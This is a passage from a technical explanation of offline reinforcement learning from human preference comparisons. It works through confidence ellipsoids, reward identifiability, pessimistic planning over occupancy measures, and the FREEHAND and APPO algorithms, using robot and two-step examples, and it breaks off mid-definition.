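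The fact that x_i comes from a trajectory affects the argument only through the range of θᵀx_i. V_i stays between −1 and 1 whether the label covers one step or a thousand. The proof takes the recorded trajectories as given, so the bound holds whatever policy produced them, and the estimator does not require a model of how the robot's actions change its surroundings. The proof does assume that the labels are independent and follow the BTL model.

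The structure of the proof comes from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, who studied how to score d items, such as chess players or search results, from comparisons between them. They found that, apart from constant factors, the error shrinks at the same rate with comparisons as with numerical scores, even though a comparison supplies at most one bit. However, those factors depend on how far apart two items' scores can be. If there is no limit B on the scores, the worst-case error in estimating them from comparisons is infinite. For trajectories, the possible gap grows with the number of steps, so a factor that is constant in a ranking problem can become enormous.

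Removing the limit B would also cause a practical problem, because a finite MLE might not exist. If LL wins all ten of its comparisons with RR, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as a + b grows. With the limit, θ̂ in this example lies on the edge of the permitted set, and its size depends more on the choice of B than on the labels.

### The shape of the ellipsoid

To see the shape of the confidence ellipsoid, take the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions u with Σu = μu. The eigenvalue μ is the average of (uᵀx_i)² over the pairs, so it measures how strongly the pairs contrast in direction u. In that direction the ellipsoid extends from its centre by

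β/√(μ + λ).

The set is narrow where μ is large. Where μ = 0, it extends by β/√λ, which is at least a constant times B however much data there is, because β contains the term λB². As λ approaches 0, this distance grows without limit, and only the restriction on the length of θ bounds the set.

In the two-step example, the feature difference between LL and RR contributes the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and the difference between LR and RL contributes [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. If every pair compares LL with RR, Σ is the first matrix. If half the pairs compare LL with RR and half compare LR with RL, Σ is the average of the two matrices, which is the identity matrix I, so the ellipsoid is a circle.

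A third possibility is to draw both trajectories independently from a policy that picks L or R with equal probability. At each step, the difference is 0 half the time, when the two trajectories choose the same action, and 1 or −1 otherwise, so its square averages 1/2. The differences at the two steps are independent, so their product averages 0 and Σ approaches I/2.

The table shows how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction as λ approaches 0. It also includes a dataset in which only 1% of the pairs compare LR with RL.

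| Pairs in the dataset | Σ | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL with RR only | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 0.71β | no limit |
| 99% LL with RR, 1% LR with RL | [[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]] | 0.71β | 7.1β |
| Half LL with RR, half LR with RL | I | β | β |
| Two random trajectories | I/2 | 1.41β | 1.41β |

In the 99% dataset, Σ is invertible, so in principle the labels determine both a and b, but only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons help to separate the two steps. Shah and colleagues describe the same effect for items. Their Σ is the Laplacian of a graph that links two items whenever someone compared them. The error measured in the norm of Σ does not depend on which pairs people compared, but the bound on the ordinary squared distance between the estimated and true scores is larger by a factor of 1/λ₂, where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. That eigenvalue is small when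 only a few comparisons connect one group of items to another. If no comparisons connect two groups, the data cannot determine how the scores in one group relate to those in the other.

Random pairs produce an ellipsoid 1.41 times as wide as the balanced design does, so they need twice as many labels for the same precision. This is because, of the 16 equally likely ordered pairs, four contain identical trajectories, so both labels are equally likely, and eight contain trajectories that differ at only one step. Someone who has recorded equal numbers of the four trajectories but has not yet collected labels could therefore do better, as measured by Σ, by pairing LL with RR and LR with RL than by pairing at random.

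This advice can be wrong because Σ measures how often the pairs contrast in a direction, but not how predictable the answers are. Suppose a = b = 3. LL then beats RR by 6, and people pick it 99.75% of the time, so these labels are almost useless for measuring a + b. Pairs that differ at one step have a gap of only 3, where the slope of the logistic curve is about 18 times larger. If we weight each pair by its slope, the random pairs are almost five times as informative about a + b as the balanced design, although their Σ is half as large. Lemma 5.1 assigns the smallest possible slope to every pair, which keeps the bound valid, but the true uncertainty can have a different shape from the ellipsoid.

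### What comparisons cannot identify

If uᵀx_i = 0 for every pair in the dataset, then θ and θ + u give every label the same probability, so more labels on the same pairs can't distinguish them. Whether the difference between them matters depends on the trajectories missing from the dataset.

If no two possible trajectories with the same start state differ in direction u, then uᵀφ(τ) depends only on the start state. Replacing θ with θ + u then changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the ambiguity does not affect the ranking of policies. If some such pairs do differ in direction u but the dataset contains none of them, the choice between two policies may depend on the component of θ along u, which the labels do not determine.

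Adding a constant c to the reward at every step leaves comparisons and the choice of policy unchanged only if all trajectories have the same length. If one trajectory lasts 40 steps and the other 25, the difference between their returns changes by 15c. Comparisons then provide information about c, and c also affects the choice of policy, because a positive c favours policies that make the episode last longer.

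A more general way to change the reward without changing any choice is potential shaping, which Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999. It assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and, at each step, adds the next state's potential to the reward and subtracts the current state's. Along a trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If all episodes end with the same potential, the total reward of every complete trajectory from a given start state changes by the same amount, so comparing these trajectories cannot reveal the change, and no policy gains an advantage over another. For the robot arm, this could mean adding a bonus for getting the cup into the gripper and subtracting the same amount on the next step, whatever the arm does then.

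Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited data would determine almost everything else about the reward. Their setting differs slightly from the one here in that episodes never end, later rewards count for less, and the reward may depend on the next state. They assume that people compare all possible trajectories from all start states, with the same kind of noise as in the BTL model. These comparisons determine the reward except for potential shaping in which every start state has the same potential, and except for the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Neither exception affects a policy in the same environment, but the second could cause problems if someone reused the learned reward in an environment where those transitions occur.

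Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments of any length, and not only complete trajectories, their comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Fragments can start and end in different states, so the potentials no longer cancel. The theorem also allows comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, which reveal the absolute level of reward. It is hard to imagine asking a person to make that comparison, so the theorem is better read as a limit on what fragments could reveal than as a description of data someone could collect.

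Ambiguity is dangerous when reward can be shifted between steps that always occur together in the data. If every pair compares LL with RR, the entries of x_i for the two steps are always equal, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the fit. The same problem arises with the firm grip and the smooth lift that always occur together. But a new policy could choose L at step 1 and R at step 2, and its value depends on how the reward is divided between the steps, which the labels don't determine. Whether such a dataset can still support a good policy depends on its coverage.

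Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, but the weights may still not be unique. The rule comes from Shah and colleagues' problem, in which every item has its own score and people compare single items. If the comparisons link all the items, they determine the scores up to an added constant, which the rule removes. In the two-step example, each action at each step could instead have its own weight, in the order L and R at step 1, then L and R at step 2. Adding (1, 1, −1, −1) to these weights moves reward from step 2 to step 1, whatever the actions. The weights still sum to zero and every choice probability stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless because every policy's total reward is also unchanged. With the original features, the rule would require a + b = 0, which excludes the true values a = 1 and b = −0.5. The rule therefore makes sense only for suitable features, and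 the proof of Lemma 5.1 does not use it.

The size of the rewards is identifiable only because people make mistakes. A person who always picked the trajectory with the higher return would reveal the order of the returns but not the distances between them. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the order is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always earns 2, and another earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first is better on average, but if the 3 were a 5, the second would be better, even though the order of the trajectories would be the same. Under the BTL model, the error rate determines the distance, since a win rate of p corresponds to a difference in return of log(p/(1 − p)).

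The accuracy of the estimated distances therefore depends on the accuracy of the noise model. If people's choices follow a logistic curve with half the assumed steepness, all the estimated weights will be about half their true size, but the ranking of policies will not change. If the curve has a different shape, the estimator can shrink large differences more than small ones. It could then rank the steady and the risky policy wrongly even with unlimited data.

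## How does the learned reward become a policy?

The estimator gives a reward parameter θ̂ and an ellipsoid around it, which is enough to rate any single trajectory. Rating a policy also requires its occupancy measure, because a policy selects only actions, and the resulting trajectory depends partly on chance.

### Expected return as reward times visits

The state occupancy measure of a policy π, its expected number of visits to each state, is a sum of probabilities:

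d^π(s) = P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_H = s),

where the probabilities are those that result from following π. The state-action occupancy measure d^π(s, a) counts only the visits in which the policy also takes action a:

d^π(s, a) = P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … + P(s_H = s, a_H = a).

Both are expected counts, so they add up to H and not to 1.

Suppose a robot has two steps to put away a cup. At step 1 it grips the cup, which earns no reward. At step 2 it puts the cup down, which earns 1 if the cup is upright and 0.2 if it is tilted. Gripping the handle keeps the cup upright in 90% of runs, and gripping the rim does so in 40%. A policy that grips the handle has an occupancy of 1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the upright cup and 0.1 for the tilted cup, so its expected return is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.92. The expected return for gripping the rim is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.52. Both policies act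 identically at step 2, so the difference in return comes entirely from how often each reaches the upright cup rather than the tilted one.

The calculation works for any MDP. The expected return is a sum of expected rewards, one per step, and the expected reward at step h is the sum of P(s_h = s, a_h = a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. Adding up the steps first gives

J(π) = sum over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) r(s, a).

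If the reward also depends on the step, it is enough to treat the step number as part of the state. With a linear reward, θ can be taken outside the sum, so that J(π) = θ⋆ᵀφ(π), where

φ(π) = sum over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) φ(s, a).

The vector φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories of policy π. Two policies with the same φ(π) have the same expected return under every θ, even if they behave differently.

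In the bandit, φ(π) was the average of φ(s, π(s)) over the fixed state distribution ρ. Zhu and colleagues can therefore reuse their single-step algorithm, pessimistic MLE, by changing only its input state distribution q from ρ to d^π. The vector φ(π) changes from policy to policy, but the ellipsoid stays the same because it depends only on the recorded comparisons.

Computing d^π requires the transition probabilities P. If P is known, the calculation starts from ρ, applies the policy's action probabilities and then P to get the distribution of states at step 2, and repeats this until step H. This calculation uses no preference labels and introduces no statistical error.

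### Counting the reference once per step

As in the bandit, the pessimistic rating needs a reference vector v. The bandit algorithm subtracted v once, from the features of a single action. A trajectory has H actions, so the algorithm now subtracts v H times:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ(π) − Hv) − β‖φ(π) − Hv‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The factor H is easy to overlook in the paper by Zhu and colleagues, where v appears inside an average over d^π. Because d^π has total mass H rather than 1, the proof subtracts H · θ⋆ᵀv from the return.

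Subtracting v only once would leave the estimated ranking unchanged but could make the penalty large for every policy. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and uses the two actions from the bandit example, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every trajectory then has 20 as its first feature, so the comparisons provide no information about that direction. With v = (1, 0), subtracting v 20 times reduces the first feature to 0. Subtracting it once leaves 19, and with λ = 0.01 the norm in the penalty is at least 19/√0.01 = 190 for every policy.

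If the algorithm stops subtracting v when an episode ends early, the total subtracted depends on the length of the episode, and the ranking of policies can change. The algorithm has to keep subtracting v up to step H, as if the robot were waiting in a final state with no reward.

Hv is often easier to think of as the summed features of a reference trajectory, or the average of these sums over several trajectories. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average return of a reference distribution over trajectories, and they recommend using one of the two distributions that produced the data. If the reference is the behaviour policy, that policy's rating is zero. The learned policy has the highest rating, so its rating is at least zero. Its true return is therefore at least that of the behaviour policy whenever the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, even if the data cover the best policy very poorly. In practice,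 the algorithm has to estimate the behaviour policy's average features from the recordings, which according to Zhan and colleagues adds an error of about √(log(1/δ)/n).

### Theorem 5.2 and its proof

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic rating, and let β be the radius from Lemma 5.1. Theorem 5.2 of Zhu and colleagues states that for any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

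J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β‖φ(π⋆) − Hv‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

(The published statement absorbs the 2 into the constant C.) The proof is the bandit proof with the new φ(π). With J_v(π) = θ⋆ᵀ(φ(π) − Hv), the sub-optimality again splits into three terms:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J_v(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J_v(π̂)].

As before, the middle term can't be positive because π̂ has the highest rating, and the last term can't be positive if the ellipsoid contains θ⋆. The first term is the penalty plus the estimation error, each at most β times the norm. The printed proof ends with probability 1 − 2δ, but the theorem's 1 − δ is correct because the proof uses the same event twice.

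The proof evaluates each policy on its own occupancy measure. With known dynamics, that measure is exact, so all the error comes from θ̂. The learned policy may visit quite different states from the best policy, which is normally a major difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, but the proof never compares the states they visit.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove a similar result for raters who differ in reliability. Their penalty weights each comparison by the estimated slope of the preference curve instead of the smallest possible slope. But their version has no reference vector, which can make its bound very large.

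### Pessimistic ratings in the two-step example

In the two-step example, a and b are the advantages of L over R at steps 1 and 2. Suppose their estimate is (0.6, −0.2), β = 0.3, and RR is the reference. The table shows ratings of the four trajectories for two datasets. In the first, half the pairs compare LL with RR and half compare LR with RL, so Σ = I and λ can be zero. In the second, all pairs compare LL with RR, and λ = 0.01.

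| Trajectory | Features minus those of RR | Estimated gain over RR | Rating with both kinds of pair | Rating with only LL–RR pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | (1, 1) | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| LR | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.30 | −1.53 |
| RL | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.50 | −2.33 |
| RR | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both kinds of pair, the penalty is 0.3 for LR and 0.42 for LL. LR has the highest estimate and still ranks first after the penalty. LL falls just below RR because its estimated gain of 0.4 is slightly smaller than the uncertainty about it.

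With only LL–RR pairs, the penalty for LL drops to 0.30 because every label now measures the difference between LL and RR. The penalty for LR and RL rises to 2.13. LL is the best-supported plan and has the highest rating of the four, although LR has a higher estimate than LL.

That caution is justified because the labels in the second dataset determine only a + b, so the MLE could equally well have been (−0.2, 0.6). A greedy policy would choose LR for the first estimate and RL for the second. The pessimistic policy chooses LL for both, with the same rating of 0.10.

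It can also miss the best trajectory. If the true values are a = 1 and b = −0.5, as before, LR is best, and choosing LL loses 0.5. Theorem 5.2 bounds the loss here by 2 · 0.3 · 7.09 ≈ 4.25, which is useless because no two trajectories differ by more than 1.5. As in the bandit, the theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π⋆, and for LL the bound is about 0.60. The data therefore guarantee a policy not much worse than LL, but they give no useful guarantee relative to LR.

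### Why the choice cannot be made state by state

If the reward were known, planning would be easy even though actions affect later states. The standard method, dynamic programming, finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses the resulting values to find the best action at the step before, and so on back to the first step. This works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

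Pessimism breaks this rule. With only LL–RR pairs, the better action at step 2 is L if the robot chose L at step 1 (0.10 against −1.53) and R if it chose R (0 against −2.33). The choice at step 1 doesn't change the state or the true reward at step 2, but it affects which combination of steps the policy relies on, and the data support only some combinations.

The reason is that the least favourable parameter differs from policy to policy. For LR it is about (−1.53, 1.91), which makes L bad at step 1 and good at step 2. For RL it is about (2.71, −2.33), which does the opposite. In both cases a + b is about 0.38, because the labels leave little room to change the sum. Dynamic programming needs one reward function for all policies, and here there isn't one. (Limiting the length of θ to B could make these parameters less extreme, but they would still differ.)

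One could restore dynamic programming by assuming the worst at each step separately. The lowest value of a in the ellipsoid is −1.53 and the lowest value of b is −2.33, so LL would be rated −3.85. No parameter in the ellipsoid has both values, and the labels directly contradict their sum. The method would then choose RR and make no use of the estimate of a + b, the only quantity the data had measured well.

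Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that this happens in general. They study MDPs with known transitions and a reward that may lie anywhere in a given set. If the uncertainty about different states is linked, the usual worst-case recursion gives the answer for the smallest set that contains the original and treats every state independently. In a large state space, that set can be much larger than the original. They give the example of a self-driving car that becomes so cautious it never approaches its destination.

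They also derive a formula that closely resembles the pessimistic rating. If the reward can differ from a nominal reward by at most α in Euclidean distance, the worst-case return of a policy is its nominal return minus α times the Euclidean length of its occupancy measure. The rating Ĵ has the same form when every state-action pair has its own feature, v = 0 and Σ + λI is the identity matrix. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states when uncertainty is equal everywhere, but when Σ comes from real comparisons, it favours policies whose visits differ from the reference in ways that people have judged.

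### Planning as a concave problem

For a finite number of states and actions, the best pessimistic policy is nevertheless computable. The trick is to optimize over occupancies instead of policies. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step h, so that d^π(s, a) is the sum of d_h(s, a) over the steps. Write φ_d for the sum of d_h(s, a)φ(s, a) over all h, s and a. The problem is to choose the numbers d_h(s, a) to

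maximize θ̂ᵀ(φ_d − Hv) − β‖φ_d − Hv‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

subject to three sets of constraints:

- sum over a of d₁(s, a) = ρ(s), for every state s;
- sum over a of d_{h+1}(s′, a) = sum over (s, a) of P_h(s′ | s, a) d_h(s, a), for every state s′ and every h from 1 to H − 1;
- d_h(s, a) ≥ 0, for every h, s and a.

P_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s at step h. The second line is a flow constraint, which requires the probability of being in a state at step h + 1 to equal the total probability that arrives there from step h.

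Every policy satisfies these constraints. Conversely, any solution gives a policy that produces it:

π_h(a | s) = d_h(s, a) / [sum over a′ of d_h(s, a′)].

In states that the solution never visits, the denominator is zero and the choice of action doesn't matter. Searching over occupancies therefore covers all policies that choose actions based on the current state and step. Policies that also remember earlier states can't produce any other occupancies.

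The constraints and φ_d are both linear in the occupancies. A norm of a linear function is convex, so subtracting it from a linear function leaves a concave objective. Every local maximum is therefore global, and standard solvers can find it. With 20 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the problem has 8,000 variables and 2,000 equality constraints, whereas there are 4²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

Without the penalty, this is the classic linear programme for MDPs. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for episodes that never end, where later rewards count for less and a single set of occupancies replaces the H sets here. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted set, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The penalty is curved, so adding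 it means the maximum can lie between the corners.

This happens in the two-step example. If the robot chooses L with probability p at step 1 and q at step 2, its rating with only LL–RR pairs is

0.6p − 0.2q − 0.3 · √((p + q)²/4.02 + (p − q)²/0.02).

LL has p = q = 1 and a rating of 0.101. The maximum rating, 0.105, is at p = 1 and q ≈ 0.977. The estimate slightly favours R at step 2, and choosing R about 2% of the time moves the policy only a little in the untested direction. LL is therefore the best of the four deterministic plans but not the best policy overall. With both kinds of pair, LR remains the best even when the robot may randomize.

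Another way to find the solution is to look for the least favourable reward first. Gadot and colleagues prove, for convex sets of rewards, that the order of maximizing over policies and minimizing over rewards does not matter. This also holds here, since the set of occupancies and the ellipsoid are both convex. In the example, the least favourable parameter is about (0.105, 0), at which the best policy gains only 0.105 over RR. Dynamic programming works again for this fixed reward, but it doesn't fully determine the policy. Because b = 0, L and R are equally good at step 2, and the right mixture of the two depends on the ellipsoid.

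Planning is tractable here because only the reward is uncertain. *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022) explains that such problems have convex formulations, even without assuming that states are independent, because a policy's return is linear in the reward. When the transitions are uncertain too, the general problem is NP-hard. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) mentions methods that evaluate policies exactly when uncertainty about transitions is linked across states, but these methods require substantial computation.

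Zhan and colleagues call the planning step in their algorithm "computationally hard in general", even with known transitions. This is consistent with the concave programme because their setting is much broader. Their reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, so single-step occupancies are not sufficient. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term in the objective.

The programme also becomes impractical when there are too many states to list, as with camera images. Gadot and colleagues instead use a policy-gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps, and prove that it converges. A confidence set such as the ellipsoid is difficult to construct for a neural reward model, so *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses pessimistic MLE in its theory but not in its experiments.

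### When are the dynamics known?

The transition probabilities P are known in route planning on a fixed map and in board games, where the rules determine the next position apart from the opponent's move. When P can't be written down but a simulator is available, one can still estimate φ(π) as accurately as desired by running the policy many times. With a real robot, nobody knows exactly how likely a cup is to slip from a given grip, so the algorithm would have to estimate that from data as well.

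Text generation is the most important case in which the dynamics are known. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. The only randomness comes from sampling the tokens.

This lets us treat a whole response as a single action. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and any distribution over responses can be produced by some rule for choosing tokens. Choosing a policy for tokens is therefore the same as choosing a distribution over responses for each prompt. The prompts come from ρ whatever the model does, so the problem is again a contextual bandit, with H = 1 and q = ρ. Liu and colleagues also use the bandit for language models and leave the MDP to a supplement.

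In the bandit version, the reward doesn't have to be a sum over tokens. This suits language tasks, where quality often depends on the text as a whole. Zhan and colleagues point out that all the benchmarks in RL4LM, a collection of language tasks for reinforcement learning, use scores for complete outputs.

The reduction doesn't make long responses easy, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no algorithm can list them all, and a dataset contains almost none of them. The learner has to use the features to generalize from the responses people judged to other responses. If those features are sums over tokens, the limit L on the length of the feature vector grows with the number of tokens, and the slope constant κ grows just as it would in the MDP.

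The reduction fails when users or tools reply during the conversation. If an assistant asks a clarifying question before it answers, the conversation includes a reply that the assistant did not write, so it can't choose the whole conversation as a single action. Treating each of its messages as a separate bandit problem also fails, because the first message influences later prompts. For example, a vague question is more likely to get a vague answer, which the assistant then has to work with.

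Tools do not always cause this problem. A calculator returns the same result for the same input, so a program can compute the next state exactly. A web search or a human reply is unpredictable, so computing d^π would require a model of how the search engine or the user responds.

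## What if the dynamics are unknown or the reward is not linear?

The planning method above needs the transition probabilities and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For a real robot arm, we rarely know the probabilities, and a neural network that scores videos is not linear in its weights. Zhan and colleagues remove both restrictions with the FREEHAND algorithm and an extension for unknown dynamics. Their guarantees are very general, but the planning step is usually too hard to compute. Two later algorithms, APPO and OPAC, replace that step.

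### FREEHAND line by line

Let R(τ) now stand for any candidate reward for a whole trajectory, whether or not it is a sum over steps. The user chooses a class 𝒢 of candidates, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can represent. Under the BTL model, each candidate predicts that a person picks τ over τ′ with probability σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)). (The paper also allows other increasing curves.) FREEHAND takes the n labelled pairs, a slack ζ, a reference distribution over trajectories and the true transition probabilities. It has three steps:

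1. Find the candidate R̂ in 𝒢 with the highest log-likelihood, which is the MLE.
2. Keep every R in 𝒢 whose log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of R̂. These candidates form the confidence set.
3. Return the policy π that maximizes the lowest value, over all R in the confidence set, of J(π; R) − J(ref; R).

J(π; R) is the expected reward of π if R is the true reward, and J(ref; R) is the average of R over the reference distribution.

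In the two-step example, suppose LL beats RR in 62 of 100 comparisons, and take ζ = 2 for illustration. The confidence set then contains every (a, b) in the class for which a + b lies between about 0.08 and 0.91. Each of these pairs makes the recorded labels at least e⁻² (about 14%) as probable as the best fit does. Only the class limits the difference a − b. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, a could be as low as −0.92, with b at 1. With RR as the reference, FREEHAND therefore rates LL at 0.08 and both LR and RL at −0.92, so it chooses LL.

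With a linear reward, this set is close to an ellipsoid around the MLE when n is large. It weights each pair by the slope of the preference curve at that pair's estimated gap, whereas the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues weights every pair by the smallest possible slope.

The reference distribution serves the same purpose as the vector Hv in the linear method. If R and R + c are both in 𝒢, they fit the labels equally well, but J(π; R + c) exceeds J(π; R) by c. Subtracting the reference distribution's value under the same reward cancels c.

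### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The theorem makes two assumptions besides the preference model. The true reward R⋆ must belong to 𝒢, which is called realizability, and every candidate must give rewards between 0 and some maximum R_max. Then, for any target policy π_tar and with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ c · C · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ)/n).

Here c is a universal constant, and the slack ζ must be a suitable constant times log(𝒩/δ).

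The bracketing number 𝒩 measures the size of 𝒢. It counts how many pairs of lower and upper bounds it takes to enclose the choice probabilities of every candidate to within 1/n. For a finite class, 𝒩 is at most the number of candidates. The bound grows slowly with 𝒩 because 𝒩 appears inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the bound by about 30% when δ = 0.05.

The slope constant κ now covers return differences between −R_max and R_max.

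The factor C describes coverage. For a candidate R, let e(τ) = R⋆(τ) − R(τ) be its error. C is the largest value, over all R in 𝒢, of the ratio

[average of e under π_tar − average of e under the reference] / √(average of (e(τ) − e(τ′))² over recorded pairs),

or zero if the ratio is never positive. The denominator is the typical error in the return differences that people judged, and the numerator is the resulting error in the comparison between the target policy and the reference. C is therefore large if a candidate can fit the recorded pairs well and still misjudge the target policy. The class matters here as much as the data do, because a restricted class leaves fewer ways to be wrong about trajectories that nobody recorded. If the reference is one of the two distributions that produced the data, C is at most the square root of the trajectory coverage, and it reaches that value in the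 worst case, when 𝒢 contains all functions.

The proof first shows that the confidence set contains R⋆. It compares any fixed candidate R with R⋆ by dividing the probability that R assigns to the recorded labels by the probability that R⋆ assigns to them. This ratio has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The log-likelihood of R is therefore unlikely to exceed that of R⋆ by more than log(1/δ). Applying this bound to all 𝒩 brackets at once replaces log(1/δ) with about log(𝒩/δ), which explains the size of ζ.

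Next, a standard result on maximum likelihood shows that every candidate in the set assigns nearly the same probabilities to people's choices as R⋆ does, with a mean squared error of order log(𝒩/δ)/n. Converting errors in probabilities into errors in return differences introduces a factor of κ, because a change in return alters the probabilities least where the preference curve is flattest. The rest of the proof is the pessimism argument from the bandit, where C limits how far the worst-case rating can undervalue π_tar.

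### How the ellipsoid bound comes back

In the linear case, R(τ) = θᵀφ(τ), and the error of a candidate is e(τ) = (θ⋆ − θ)ᵀφ(τ). Replace the average over pairs in the denominator of C with the average over the n pairs actually recorded, which the proof allows. The denominator is then exactly ‖θ⋆ − θ‖_Σ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the numerator is at most

‖φ(π_tar) − φ(ref)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ⋆ − θ‖_Σ,

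where φ(ref) is the average feature vector of the reference. The second factor cancels, so C is at most ‖φ(π_tar) − φ(ref)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. This is the norm in Theorem 5.2 of Zhu and colleagues, with Hv = φ(ref) and λ = 0.

For d features, log 𝒩 is at most a constant times d · log(HLBn), because a trajectory's feature vector has length at most HL. The bound therefore has the same form as before, up to logarithmic factors: κ√(d/n) times the norm. The slope constant κ can be smaller, because returns between 0 and R_max differ by at most R_max, whereas the linear method allows differences of up to 2HLB. For R_max = HLB = 2, κ is about 9.5 instead of 57.

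### Why trajectory rewards require memory

Suppose a robot sees a red or a blue cup at step 1 and picks it up. At step 2, its camera shows only a closed gripper, and it must choose the left or the right shelf. The person is satisfied if red cups go left and blue cups go right. If both colours are equally common, a policy that depends only on the current state succeeds at most half the time, while one that also depends on the colour seen at step 1 can succeed every time.

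No sum of step rewards can express this preference. Under any such sum, the returns for red-left and blue-right add up to the same total as the returns for red-right and blue-left, because both totals contain the same four step rewards. But the person's satisfaction adds up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

FREEHAND therefore searches over history-dependent policies, which can use all earlier states and actions. Treating the whole history as the state would restore the usual setting, but with 100 states and 4 actions there are about 10⁵¹ possible histories at step 20. Occupancies of single states and actions also no longer determine a policy's value. For example, a policy that plays LL or RR with equal probability has the same occupancies as one that picks L or R independently at each step, but a person who values consistency would prefer the first.

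### Learning the dynamics as well

When nobody knows the transition probabilities, FREEHAND-transition estimates them from the recorded trajectories. At each step h, it fits a model P̂_h by maximum likelihood to all the recorded transitions at that step, and keeps every model in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is close to that of P̂_h. It treats the distribution of start states in the same way. The planning step then looks for the policy with the best worst case over both confidence sets:

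maximize over π the minimum over R and P of [J(π; R, P) − J(ref; R)].

If only three recordings show the robot gripping the rim, the set includes models in which gripping the rim nearly always tilts the cup, so a policy that relies on that grip gets a low rating.

Theorem 4 assumes that the classes also contain the true transition probabilities. Its bound is the bound from Theorem 1 plus the term

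H · R_max · C_P · √(c · log(H𝒩_P/δ)/n),

where 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number among the transition classes. C_P compares the average error of a transition model under the target policy with its root-mean-square error on the data, separately at each step, and takes the worst case. It is never larger than the step coverage of the combined data. Even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the model has to predict only one transition at a time, because the probability of a trajectory is a product of step probabilities.

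The factor H · R_max comes from replacing the true transition probabilities with the model's, one step at a time. If the model's probabilities at each step differ from the true ones by a total of 0.1, each replacement changes the expected return by at most 0.1 · R_max, so all H replacements change it by at most 0.1 · H · R_max. In the cup example, if the cup stays upright in 85% of handle grips under the model instead of the true 90%, the total error is 0.1 and the expected return falls from 0.92 to 0.88.

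This term has no κ because the recordings show directly which state came next. With H = R_max = 20, H · R_max is 400, while κ is about 485 million. In theory, people's labels therefore limit the result far more than the dynamics do, though both figures are worst cases.

### The obstacle in worst-case planning

Finding R̂ is an ordinary fitting problem. Planning is harder because rating each policy requires solving a constrained minimization. This is manageable with a linear reward and known dynamics. The log-likelihood is then concave in θ, so the confidence set is convex, and the worst-case value is concave in the occupancies, as it was for the ellipsoid.

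A neural reward model usually removes this structure, because the set of weights that fit the labels well can have any shape. Unknown dynamics remove it even when the reward is simple, because the expected return depends on products of the transition probabilities at successive steps.

Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty, β times the negative log-likelihood. A program then alternates between small policy updates that raise the objective and small reward updates that lower it. For each reward update, it samples a trajectory from the current policy, another from the reference, and one labelled pair. It lowers the reward of the policy's trajectory, raises that of the reference trajectory, and adjusts the reward to better predict the label. They expect this to work because a similar relaxation did well in offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. But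 Theorem 1 applies to the constrained problem, and sampling from the current policy requires known dynamics or a simulator.

### APPO: a game between policy and reward

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) removes the confidence sets. Its algorithm, APPO, uses n labelled pairs and a separate set of m unlabelled pairs, all recorded with the same behaviour policy μ. The reward is again a sum over steps.

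They describe learning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first player chooses a policy π to maximize its advantage over the behaviour policy, J(π; r) − J(μ; r). The second player responds with the reward r that minimizes

J(π; r) − J(μ; r) + λ · D(r, r̂),

where r̂ is the MLE. The deviation D(r, r̂) is the average, over two trajectories drawn from the behaviour policy, of

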